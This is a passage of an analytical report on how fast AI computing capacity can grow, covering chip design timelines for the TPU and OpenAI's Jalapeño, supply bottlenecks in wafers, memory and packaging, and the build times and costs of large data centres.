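3. Verification engineers run the code in simulation and look for mistakes. They have to be thorough, since nobody can send out a software update to rewire a finished chip.
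4. Layout engineers place the circuits on the chip and wire them together, then check that signals arrive on time and that the fab can manufacture the result.
5. At tape-out, the team sends the design to the fab, which makes the masks and the first wafers.
6. The first working chips, called first silicon, go to a laboratory. The team checks whether they reach the planned speed and power, and whether they get the right answers.
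7. If there is a serious fault that software can't work around, the team changes the design, pays for new masks and waits for new chips.
8. The company tests whether the chip is reliable enough for mass production, finishes the servers and software, and starts installing.

The new masks in step 7 cost far less than the delay. A full set cost $5.7 million at 16 nm, while a three-month delay would cost the company in the earlier example $450 million.

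Reusing an existing design can save some of this work. Khazraee and colleagues modelled moving a neural-network chip to the next manufacturing process without redesigning it, and found that its total cost of ownership was about 6% higher than that of a chip designed for that process. The reused design still needs a new layout and new masks.

### How Google did it in fifteen months

According to Sato and Young, Google considered building a neural-network ASIC as early as 2006, but it became urgent only in 2013. Android phones had over a billion users at the time. If they all started using voice search for three minutes a day, Google would need twice as many data centres, according to Data Center Dynamics. The estimate assumed that Google would run the neural networks on CPUs alone.

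Google therefore set out to cut the total cost of running neural networks to a tenth of what it would be on GPUs or CPUs. It got the first TPUs working in 15 months, which included designing the architecture and hardware, building the compiler (the software that translates programs into the chip's instructions), and manufacturing, testing and installing the chips. Sato and Young say an ASIC usually takes several years.

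Google wasn't starting with a finished team, either. Norm Jouppi, the project's technical lead, recalled that it was still hiring circuit designers and verification engineers while the work was under way. Several decisions made the schedule possible:

- Google bought ordinary GPUs for training, so the chip only had to do inference.
- The team left out much of what makes a CPU hard to design. The TPU carries out its instructions strictly in order, and software controls its buffers and timing. That moved a lot of the difficulty into the compiler, which engineers can correct after the chip comes back from the fab.
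- The team chose a 28 nm process, the same generation as the Nvidia GPU Google was already using, and ordinary DDR3 memory.
- The TPU's card fitted into a hard-disk slot, up to four to a server, so Google could use the servers and buildings it already had.

Through luck or great care, the team also produced first silicon that worked well enough for Google to install it without correcting the masks. One serious fault could easily have added months.

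The TPU probably met its target. Google has never published the costs, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2016 that the chip delivered ten times better performance per watt, and a later comparison of whole servers showed an even larger gain over the GPU. The surge in voice searches that Google had feared never fully came, Data Center Dynamics reports, but Google had many other uses for the chip.

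Google's case is good evidence that a strong incentive can speed up chip design. But Google saved time largely by keeping the chip simple, and in 2013 a simple chip could still beat everything on the market by a wide margin. New chips now compete with other dedicated accelerators, so one simplified as much as Google's would probably sell poorly.

### OpenAI's nine months, and the other twenty

In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño, an inference chip developed with Broadcom. OpenAI said the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, possibly the fastest development of any advanced high-performance ASIC. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* puts the usual time for advanced chips at 18 to 24 months or longer.

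Nine months is an achievement, but it covers less than a third of the project. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) counts the nine months from the first circuit code, which leaves out the architecture stage. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. The dates below come from them, OpenAI and the analyst Peddie, who places tape-out in November 2025.

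| Milestone | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and early design begin | Mid-2024 | Happened |
| Circuit code begins | About February 2025 | Happened |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | Happened |
| Samples run AI models in the laboratory | By June 2026 | Happened |
| Tests for mass production | August 2026 | Under way at that date |
| First installation in data centres | End of 2026 | Planned |
| Larger numbers | 2027 | Planned |

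If OpenAI keeps to this plan, the project will take about 29 months from the first hiring to the first working machines: seven before the circuit code, nine more to tape-out and thirteen after it. That is almost twice as long as Google needed for the first TPU. Jalapeño is a much harder product, though. OpenAI and its partners had to build new racks of 128 chips and a network that joins up to 2,048 of them.

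OpenAI's announcements need careful reading. In June the company wrote of going "from design to production in nine months", but in August it was still testing whether the chip was ready for production. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, also spoke in June of gigawatt-scale data centres beginning in 2026. By August, OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems that year, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

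OpenAI's Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on three public models, according to the company's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. Shan and colleagues also had not seen results on long agent sessions, which they consider more realistic.

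They also think Nvidia's Blackwell chips are the wrong comparison. Rubin uses the same type of memory as Jalapeño and was already starting to reach customers in August, when OpenAI had only samples. According to a figure cited by Shan and colleagues, a Rubin system does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a GB200 system. That figure comes from Nvidia's claims and from different tests, so it doesn't prove that Rubin is better. But it shows how quickly a new chip that beats last year's can lose its lead while it waits for production.

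Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta already have their own accelerators; Meta's line is called MTIA. Amazon's 2027 date for Trainium4 is only a target. Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking into building a chip. If it took as long as OpenAI from that month, its first machines would start running around January 2029.

A new design started today would therefore come too late for a reward that has to produce results within a year or two. Companies with several generations in progress are better placed. In August 2026, OpenAI was well into designing Jalapeño's successor and had begun to plan a third chip. More money might bring both chips forward somewhat.

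### Whether AI shortens the work

OpenAI partly credits its own models for the nine months. They helped engineers try more versions of the design, sped up verification, and improved the arithmetic circuits to fit more computing power on the chip. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports that OpenAI used hundreds of AI agents to work on verification, signal timing and chip area. All About Circuits quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the amount of time saved "was very surprising to us".

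It is hard to tell how much of the speed came from AI, because nobody designed the same chip without it. OpenAI also had other advantages. Broadcom, which has long experience of turning designs into finished chips, did much of the implementation. OpenAI's engineers had designed chips before, although Peddie describes the company as one that had not. Richard Ho, Ravi Narayanaswami and Chris Leary, who presented Jalapeño at the Hot Chips conference, are among the 76 names on the talk about Google's first TPU. Shan and colleagues believe that AI did speed up the design, but they also point to heavy spending, pragmatic choices and an exceptionally strong team.

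OpenAI sells these AI tools, so it has an interest in promoting this claim. The claim is still plausible, because verification consists largely of writing tests, running them and tracing failures, which is close to the programming that AI agents already do well.

The evidence is stronger for the software that runs on the chip, because OpenAI could compare programs written by AI with programs written by people. For selected parts of one language model, the AI's programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts. AI also helped the team get three models, which were not in its original plans, running at high performance within two months. If other companies can do the same, Nvidia's lead in software will protect it less than it used to.

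Faster design shortens only part of the schedule, however. If AI alone cut the time between circuit code and tape-out from 18 months to nine, Jalapeño would have taken 38 months without it instead of 29, so AI saved about a quarter of the total. Even if AI cut that stage to nothing, 20 months would remain. AI could also shorten some of that time, such as the architecture work and the testing of first silicon, but not the time the wafers spend in the fab.

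## How quickly factories can make more AI chips

Once a chip is designed, a factory needs spare capacity to make it. The claim's second premise is that factories can make many more accelerators. They are already raising output fast. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A big reward would have to make output grow faster than that.

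### Bottlenecks and expensive inputs

A bottleneck is an input whose increase would raise output even if nothing else changed. Suppose a manufacturer gets enough logic each day for 120 accelerators, enough packaging for 110 and enough memory for 100. It can finish 100. More logic would only pile up in a warehouse. More memory would raise output, but only to 110, where packaging becomes the bottleneck. In symbols:

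output = min(*L*/*l*, *P*/*p*, *M*/*m*)

The capital letters stand for the supplies of logic, packaging and memory, and the small letters for the amount of each that goes into one accelerator.

The most expensive input is not always the bottleneck. In 2024, AI chip designers spent about three times as much on memory as on packaging, but packaging limited production at the end of that year.

### From blank wafer to accelerator

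To make logic chips, TSMC coats a wafer 300 millimetres across with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a circuit pattern onto it, etches some material away and adds more. It repeats this for dozens of layers, which takes around three to four months on an advanced process. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC then tests the wafer and cuts it into dies, the individual pieces of silicon. A die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so Nvidia's Blackwell chips use two.

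HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which is made on separate wafers. The memory maker stacks the DRAM dies and connects them vertically, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer of a 12-layer stack had a 99% chance of working, only 0.99¹² = 89% of the stacks would work. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished accelerator. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about two months, which leaves three for the memory. HBM also competes with accelerators for logic wafers, because the base die at the bottom of each stack contains control circuits. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) lists base dies among the uses of its 3 nm process.

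CoWoS packaging joins logic and memory on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with very dense wiring. The industry counts packaging capacity in wafers per month, which can mislead because packages are getting bigger. TSMC plans to go from packages 5.5 times the area of the largest possible die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. By area alone, a wafer has room for 15 of the smaller packages but only five of the larger ones, though each larger package also holds more computing power.

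Turning a blank logic wafer into a shipped accelerator takes about half a year, even when factories are idle and have every material in stock.

### How much of each input AI already uses

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers (those made on 3 to 5 nm processes). Epoch AI's *Methodology* later revised these shares to 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic.

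To estimate how much logic, memory and packaging the four companies used, Epoch AI adds its sales figures for each chip to the number made but not yet sold. It multiplies the total by the amount of each input in the chip, with an allowance for failures. It then assigns the result to the quarter when the factories did the work, which is often the quarter before the sale.

World supply is harder to estimate, and Epoch AI uses a different method for each input:

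- For logic, it works backwards from TSMC's revenue. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At about $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers, and if TSMC makes 90% of the world's supply, the total is about 445,000.
- For memory, it divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's estimated share of the market.
- For packaging, it takes analysts' estimates of capacity at the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between.

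Many of these numbers are educated guesses, so Epoch AI gives each a range and runs the calculation many times with values drawn from the ranges. The annual results are reasonably reliable, but some of the quarterly ones are unreliable. In early 2025, for instance, a sizable share of the runs had the four companies using more packaging than existed. Epoch AI's counts of 3 nm wafers are also 4 to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. None of these errors is nearly large enough to close the gap between 10% and 90%.

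The meaning of these shares is more debatable. Factories make HBM and CoWoS packages almost entirely for AI, so AI companies would use most of the supply even in a glut. A 90% share therefore doesn't prove that memory was a bottleneck. But AI companies could get little more memory or packaging by outbidding other buyers, because they already use most of the supply.

### From packaging to memory to everything at once

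CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026). TrendForce is a Taiwanese market research firm. The shortage was worst in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used 98 to 99% of what TSMC could package. TSMC was already expanding quickly:

| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers per month | Growth over the year |
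|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |
| 2026 (estimate) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4× |

The growth figures compare the midpoints of the ranges. Packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years in response to demand. By the last quarter of 2025, the four designers were using only 84% of it.

Meanwhile, the memory supply was tightening. The same companies' share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 64% in the last quarter of 2024 to 97% a year later. Newer chips also needed more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 in the H100.

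Over the full year, the four companies' use of HBM rose 2.6-fold in dollar terms, from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion, while the world market grew only 1.9-fold. The rest of their growth came from taking a larger share of the market, partly because American export controls shut out Chinese buyers from December 2024. Their share has now reached 97%, so it can't rise much further.

Next came a shortage of 3 nm wafers. According to TrendForce, AI chips moved from 4 nm to 3 nm between late 2025 and 2026, before most high-end phone and PC processors had moved to 2 nm. Samsung and Intel lagged behind TSMC at 3 nm. Chip designers also settle most of their designs one to three years in advance, so they couldn't easily switch to another manufacturer.

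In January 2026, TSMC's managers said the main bottleneck for AI was their own wafer supply rather than electricity, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. They are better placed to judge their own order book than the world's power supply.

Packaging also remained a problem. In the July *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth". 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that the gap between demand and supply was still large in October, and that Wei could not tell whether it would widen or narrow.

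All three inputs were short in 2026, and which one held a company back depended on what it had reserved. TrendForce reports that Nvidia had booked wafers, packaging, memory and special glass fibre early, while component shortages hurt Google's growth. Spending more on just one input would have done little, because a shortage of another would soon have limited production.

### What the phone makers' wafers could add

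How many more accelerators could AI companies have made in 2025 by outbidding phone and PC makers for logic wafers, if the supply of memory had stayed the same?

1. Factories made about 3.8 million advanced logic wafers that year. Suppose AI companies had taken another 5% of them, or 190,000 wafers.
2. A wafer costs about $18,500 and the logic in a B200 about $900, so one wafer supplies roughly 20 B200s. The extra wafers would have supplied 3.8 million. For comparison, Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025.
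3. Each B200 also needs about $2,900 of HBM, so 3.8 million of them would have needed $11 billion worth.
4. The four designers had left about 10% of a $35 billion market, or $3.5 billion. That is enough memory for 1.2 million B200s, even if they had bought every remaining stack.

About two thirds of the extra logic would have had no memory. By the last quarter of 2025, only 3% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply was left, enough for about 116,000 B200s per quarter.

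If everything else had been unlimited, taking over all the world's advanced logic would have allowed ten times as many accelerators. Taking over all the packaging would have allowed 15% more, and all the memory 11% more.

Chipmakers can get around the memory limit by putting less memory on each chip. A B200 has 192 gigabytes, a third less than a B300, and each counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. If Nvidia made B200s instead of B300s, the same supply of memory would be enough for 50% more chips, with 50% more peak computing power in total. But packaging would have limited the increase to about 15% in 2025, and chips with less memory are worse at running large models.

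New chip designs help more. Rubin has as much memory as a B300 but counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents, so it provides 3.5 times as much peak computing power per gigabyte. The gain in real work is probably smaller, because Rubin's memory is less than three times as fast as the B300's.

Nvidia's output of computing power can grow quickly despite shortages, mostly because its chips are getting better. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, only 31% more than it sold in 2025. Together they would provide 23 million H100-equivalents, or 3.9 per chip. Even if every chip Nvidia sold in 2025 had been a Blackwell, that year's total would have been about 11 million. A reward offered today can't speed up these improvements much, because Nvidia began designing this year's chips long ago.

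### How long each kind of expansion takes

| Expansion | Time until extra output |
|---|---|
| Making accelerators instead of phone chips | About 6 months |
| Adding packaging lines | Roughly 1 to 2 years |
| Upgrading an existing fab | About 2 years |
| Building a new fab | 4 to 5 years |

The first time is how long it takes to make an accelerator, if a design for the same process already exists. TSMC can't turn a half-finished phone wafer into an accelerator, so it has to start with a blank one.

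TSMC also doesn't sell its wafers to the highest bidder. It said in April that it does not "play favorites among our customers", and Wei said in July that it would not suddenly charge four or five times as much. AI companies can probably get a larger share of the wafers through negotiation and long-term orders rather than a single huge bid.

TSMC's accounts suggest that very little production shifted from phone chips to AI chips in 2026. Phone revenue rose from about $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $9.8 billion in the third. Its share of total revenue fell from 26% to 21% because other revenue grew faster, with the category that includes AI chips rising from $21.9 billion to $31.8 billion. Revenue is a rough guide to the number of wafers made for each use, because prices change and phone sales are seasonal. Still, most of the growth seems to have come from new output and higher prices.

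The time for packaging lines is an inference from TSMC's record. TSMC nearly doubled its capacity within a year, which would have been hard if each line took much longer than two years to set up. TrendForce expects TSMC's CoWoS capacity to grow by over 60% by 2027, but thinks the shortage will only "begin to ease slightly" even then. Some customers have gone to other packaging companies, such as SPIL and Amkor, or to Intel's competing technology, EMIB. Wei welcomed the competition, because more packaging elsewhere means TSMC can sell more wafers.

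The last two times come from Epoch AI. Upgrading a fab takes about two years because new equipment, largely from ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then have to install it and raise the share of working chips to an acceptable level. TSMC can partly avoid this wait by converting its 5 nm machines to make 3 nm wafers, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version of the 5 nm process, so each conversion reduces the capacity available to make them.

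Epoch AI estimates that a new fab takes about three years to build, plus time for permits and preparation. That fits Wei's estimate of three to five years, but TSMC's recent plans look faster. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with production to begin in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement.

TSMC may have started work before it announced the fab, and it already has other fabs, trained staff and suppliers in Tainan. A fab also starts production well before it reaches full output. Even so, four to five years seems too pessimistic for an experienced manufacturer adding a fab next to its existing ones. That estimate is more realistic for a new site, and may be optimistic for a company that has never run a fab.

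Wei has also said that introducing a new technology takes five to seven years. That time includes inventing the manufacturing process, so the estimate doesn't apply to making more of an existing chip.

TSMC's second Arizona fab is a good test of how much urgency can speed up a new factory. In April 2026 the building was complete, but TSMC planned to start production only in the second half of 2027. By October, after months of extreme demand, the company had narrowed this to the third quarter, which moved the start forward by three months at most. Production will still begin at least 14 months after the building was finished, which fits Epoch AI's estimate for equipment.

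Equipment supply could also become a limit. TSMC said on a call in July that it expected no bottleneck in its expansion plans because it arranges orders with toolmakers well in advance. Those orders cover its planned growth, but a sudden reward for making more chips would require machines that nobody has ordered. On the same call, a Morgan Stanley analyst said ASML had just announced an increase in EUV capacity for 2028. Until then, additional machines for one chipmaker may well mean fewer for another.

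Memory makers have already received something close to the large reward described in the claim. Epoch AI reports that all three big suppliers had effectively sold out of HBM by May 2026. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. Epoch AI still expected the shortage to last through 2027.

On this evidence, a big reward could add little to world output in its first year beyond what chipmakers had already planned. More packaging lines and upgraded fabs could raise output meaningfully in the second year, but only if memory makers expanded just as quickly. Multiplying the growth already under way would probably take longer.

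### Plenty of power, too few chips

China has plenty of electricity but too few AI chips. American export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to the best accelerators, HBM and advanced lithography machines. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

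Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, because a building can't run more computers than it can cool. They concluded that four buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes that about 76% of the rack space is in use, which lowers the estimate to roughly 217 megawatts. Only three of the four buildings were running in early November 2026, using 170 megawatts.

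Cottier and Bye estimate that these buildings at Horinger held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each with 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, and 8,000 older ones. The total is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre by that measure, or 3 to 12% across the range.

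Horinger also gets less computing power from its electricity, with about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt compared with about 1,240 at Stargate Abilene. Cheap power makes this inefficiency affordable but doesn't solve the chip shortage. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home, reports Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

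Memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with memory from four sources:

| Memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory in place of HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from stockpiles and 2025 smuggling | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the chips therefore avoid the HBM shortage. These are Ascend 950PRs, which Huawei designed for the stage when a language model processes its input. This stage depends less on memory speed than generating the answer does. American companies could try the same approach in an emergency, though such chips would suit fewer tasks.

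The stockpile will probably run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is moving production to HBM, and SemiAnalysis expects its HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even with that increase, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese HBM.

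## How long a data centre takes to build and what it costs

Published build times for data centres that can power and cool accelerators range from 122 days to more than four years, partly because they are counted from different starting points. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, count from the purchase of the land and say delivery can take more than four years. Goldman Sachs counts from when the developer has its permits and gives 18 to 24 months for a typical project, according to the American Public Power Association. The median time, counted from land clearing, is about 18 months, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*.

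Companies also differ on when a site counts as finished. Some call it operational when it first draws power, and others wait until a cluster of computers is online.

### Three milestones, and how outsiders date them

Epoch AI compares large campuses using three dates:

1. Construction starts when land clearing or building work becomes visible, or when a local permit shows that it has begun.
2. First operation is the earliest sign that the site is running computers or drawing power for them.
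3. The gigawatt milestone is the earliest date when total facility power reaches 1 GW, which leaves about 710 to 830 megawatts for the computers themselves. The campus may be far from finished.

Land clearing is easy to see in satellite images. Free images are available roughly every three days, but they are coarse and clouds can block the view. Sharper images are available only sporadically, so Epoch AI combines them with permits and company statements.

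The start of operations is harder to date because it happens indoors. Epoch AI assumes a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then, Epoch AI uses the date when it is.

Estimates of when a data centre will be finished can be rough. Epoch AI used a rule of thumb for two buildings at Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which account for 127 of its 1,037 megawatts. It assumed that their roofs were finished in late January 2026, added five months, and then added four more because the cooling equipment was incomplete, which gave a date of 19 October.

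A building can also look finished but be idle. Epoch AI had expected four buildings at Stargate Abilene to be running by 1 April 2026. Three weeks after that date, Oracle wrote that only 200 megawatts were operating, or two buildings' worth. Epoch AI then moved the date for the next two buildings to late May, according to its *Changelog*.

Epoch AI estimates a site's power by measuring its cooling equipment, as it did at Horinger. At a Google building in Omaha, it estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly what a permit implied. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, it mistook another type of cooler for cooling towers and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts. It now thinks four in five of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. That is accurate enough to tell a 200-megawatt site from a gigawatt one, but an error of that size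 can easily shift the estimated date when a site reaches a gigawatt by months.

### What a gigawatt costs

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost of a large AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt. Of this, $30 billion was for computing hardware and $14 billion was for the building, its electrical and cooling equipment, construction labour and land. Its December 2026 figure is $38 billion, with $26 billion for hardware and $12 billion for the rest.

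The apparent 14% price cut is probably just a change of unit. The 2025 figure was per gigawatt of server power, which is IT power without the shared equipment. Dividing the three old figures by 1.14, Epoch AI's factor for that equipment, gives $38.6 billion, $26.3 billion and $12.3 billion, which match the new figures almost exactly.

The cost per gigawatt of facility power is lower still because some of the electricity goes to cooling and losses. If these add 30% to the computers' power use, a 1-gigawatt site has 0.77 gigawatts for computers, and 0.77 × $38 billion is about $29 billion. Epoch AI rounds this to $30 billion, as it did in 2025.

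| One gigawatt of | Hardware, $ billion | Everything else, $ billion | Total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server power | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| IT power | 26 | 12 | 38 |
| Facility power, with 30% overhead | 20 | 9 | 29 |

The same confusion affects other published estimates. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (Investing.com, 2025) reports estimates of $35 billion per gigawatt from the broker Bernstein and $50 to $60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein assumes $5.9 million for each rack of 72 Blackwell chips and its share of the site, which at $35 billion per gigawatt implies about 170 kilowatts per rack. Such a rack has an IT power of about 150 kilowatts, so Bernstein probably meant facility power, and its estimate should be compared with Epoch AI's $30 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure was higher because it was based on later, more expensive chips. Nvidia also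 has a commercial interest in the estimate, since it sells much of the equipment.

Epoch AI applies the same rate, $38 million per megawatt, to every site. Its $31.2 billion for Abilene is that rate times 824 megawatts, so it isn't evidence of what anyone paid there. The true figure may well be higher, because Abilene has its own gas plant. An empty building with power and cooling typically costs $9 to $11 billion per gigawatt, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Crusoe, which built Abilene, spends $19.2 billion per gigawatt including gas plants, its chief executive told a group of Stanford students. If that means per gigawatt of IT power, using it instead of Epoch AI's $12 billion raises the total by 19%, from $38 billion to about $45 billion.

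Developers have a good reason to pay extra for speed. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year. This includes 24% of the purchase price of servers and networking, to cover wear and the cost of capital. On $26 billion of hardware, that is $6.2 billion a year, or $520 million a month. Electricity costs about $590 million a year at the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company whose chips sit in a warehouse for a month therefore loses almost as much as it would spend on a year of electricity.

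The total annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the chips stay useful for three years and falls to $7 billion if they stay useful for seven.

### Five campuses against the same clock

Epoch AI has dated the stages of five well-known projects in *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Meta Hyperion*. The times below are measured from the start of construction. Megawatt figures are for IT power at first operation. The times to reach a gigawatt are calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of IT power and overhead.

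| Campus | Already there | Start | First operation | 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Factory building | April 2024 | 4 months (35 MW) | Not reached |
| Colossus 2 | Warehouse | February 2025 | 8 months (239 MW) | 16 months at most |
| New Carlisle | Farmland | February 2024 | 16 months (398 MW) | 25 months |
| Abilene | 200 MW substation | May 2024 | 16 months (103 MW) | 29 months |
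| Hyperion | State-owned industrial site | December 2024 | 48 months (forecast) | 48 months (forecast) |

xAI built the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days by converting a closed Electrolux plant, which already had walls and a roof. By Epoch AI's dates, the site had 100,000 H100s and 139 megawatts after 131 days, close to the widely cited 122. It reached 278 megawatts after ten months and passed 300 only in July 2025, 15 months after the start. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* is therefore wrong to say that xAI built a 300-megawatt facility in 122 days.

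For Colossus 2, xAI again started with an existing building, paying $80 million for a site that included a warehouse, according to Baxtel's *xAI*. It put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. The first 110,000 Blackwell chips were running by mid-October 2025, less than eight months after land clearing began. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, citing SemiAnalysis, gives a shorter time of six months to reach 200 megawatts. That probably refers to the cooling equipment, because a satellite image from early September shows enough to cool 200 megawatts.

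Bisnow also reported that a full gigawatt was possible three months later. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. 3DTested reported that satellite images suggested the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling at the time. According to Epoch AI, it reached 946 megawatts of IT power in mid-June. Musk's announcement was therefore up to five months early, but xAI still built the site faster than anyone else on this list. By the end of November, Colossus 2 had grown to 1,246 megawatts in Epoch AI's latest ranking, overtaking New Carlisle as the largest site by IT power.

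New Carlisle is a fairer test of building from nothing, because the site was corn and soybean fields in early 2024, according to Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. Amazon opened seven buildings there after 16 months, and the site passed a gigawatt of facility power in March 2026. Cleanview's own satellite analysis gives the same month for the gigawatt.

Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt about ten months faster than Amazon's New Carlisle campus, with nearly nine of those months gained before first operation. Colossus 2 then took eight months to go from its first computers to a gigawatt, and New Carlisle took nine. Amazon also started with a larger first phase. The early gap suggests that the existing warehouse was a big part of xAI's advantage, though xAI also saved time by bringing its own power.

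Even for a single building, the measured build time depends heavily on which start and end dates are used. Cleanview says the first two buildings at Abilene took 12 months, the fastest it has measured. It counts from September 2024, when the walls began to go up, though land clearing had begun in May. It also relies on the company's announcement that both buildings were operating in September 2025, while Epoch AI thinks the second wasn't fully running until late December. The second building took 19 months if counted from the start of land clearing to Epoch AI's date.

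Thousands of people worked around the clock on those two buildings. The next two were due to open in March 2026 but opened in late May at the earliest, and Cleanview says they were still offline in June. Oracle said in September that it had handed over six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started in early November, though nobody had confirmed that date when Epoch AI recorded it. Abilene also had a 200-megawatt substation from the start, enough for the first two buildings, while New Carlisle began as fields.

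Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, is the slowest of the five even though the buildings went up quickly. Louisiana had bought the land for industry in 2006, according to Blackridge Research's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center*. Two roofs were finished by April 2026 and three buildings were complete by September, 21 months after land clearing began. Under the 150-day rule, the first computers would have been running that month. Epoch AI still lists the site as having zero operating capacity because it expects the buildings to sit unused until two gas-fired power plants are ready, which is due at the end of 2028. If so, faster construction alone would not have the computers running any sooner. Meta might find temporary power for part of the campus before then, in which case the 48-month estimate would be too pessimistic.

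Construction method matters more to building speed than which company is building, according to SynMax, a firm that monitors construction by satellite. SynMax reviewed 138 projects in the United States and elsewhere that were due in 2025. Meta built the fastest one, but across its 11 projects it was slower than the industry average.

Epoch AI's own forecasts were too optimistic as well. In November 2025, it expected five American sites to reach a gigawatt of facility power by July 2026:

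| Site | Forecast | Outcome by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | March |
| Colossus 2 | February | Between April and June |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March (borderline) | About 0.8 GW |
| Meta Prometheus | May | About 0.8 GW |
| Abilene | July | November |

The last column uses Epoch AI's usual overhead of 20% for Microsoft and Meta. All five sites were late, even though Epoch AI made the forecasts only two to eight months ahead, using satellite pictures of the construction. Prometheus missed its forecast partly because Epoch AI had included some buildings that it later found weren't for AI.

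For a reward offered today, the build times at New Carlisle and Abilene are the most relevant. A builder starting on open land could expect the first computers after about 16 months and a gigawatt after 25 to 29 months. That is too late to help in the first year, and only part of the capacity would be ready in the second. Converting an empty factory or warehouse is considerably faster, but only where enough power is available nearby, and Colossus 1, which was built this way, never grew beyond 340 megawatts.

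### The 2026 dispute over delays

In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate predicted that 30 to 50% of the data-centre capacity due that year would not be ready by the end of it. Headlines soon turned this into a claim that half of America's data centres were delayed or cancelled. Two other firms that track construction then published seemingly opposite findings, but the three firms were counting different things.

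| Firm | What it counted | What counts as late | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
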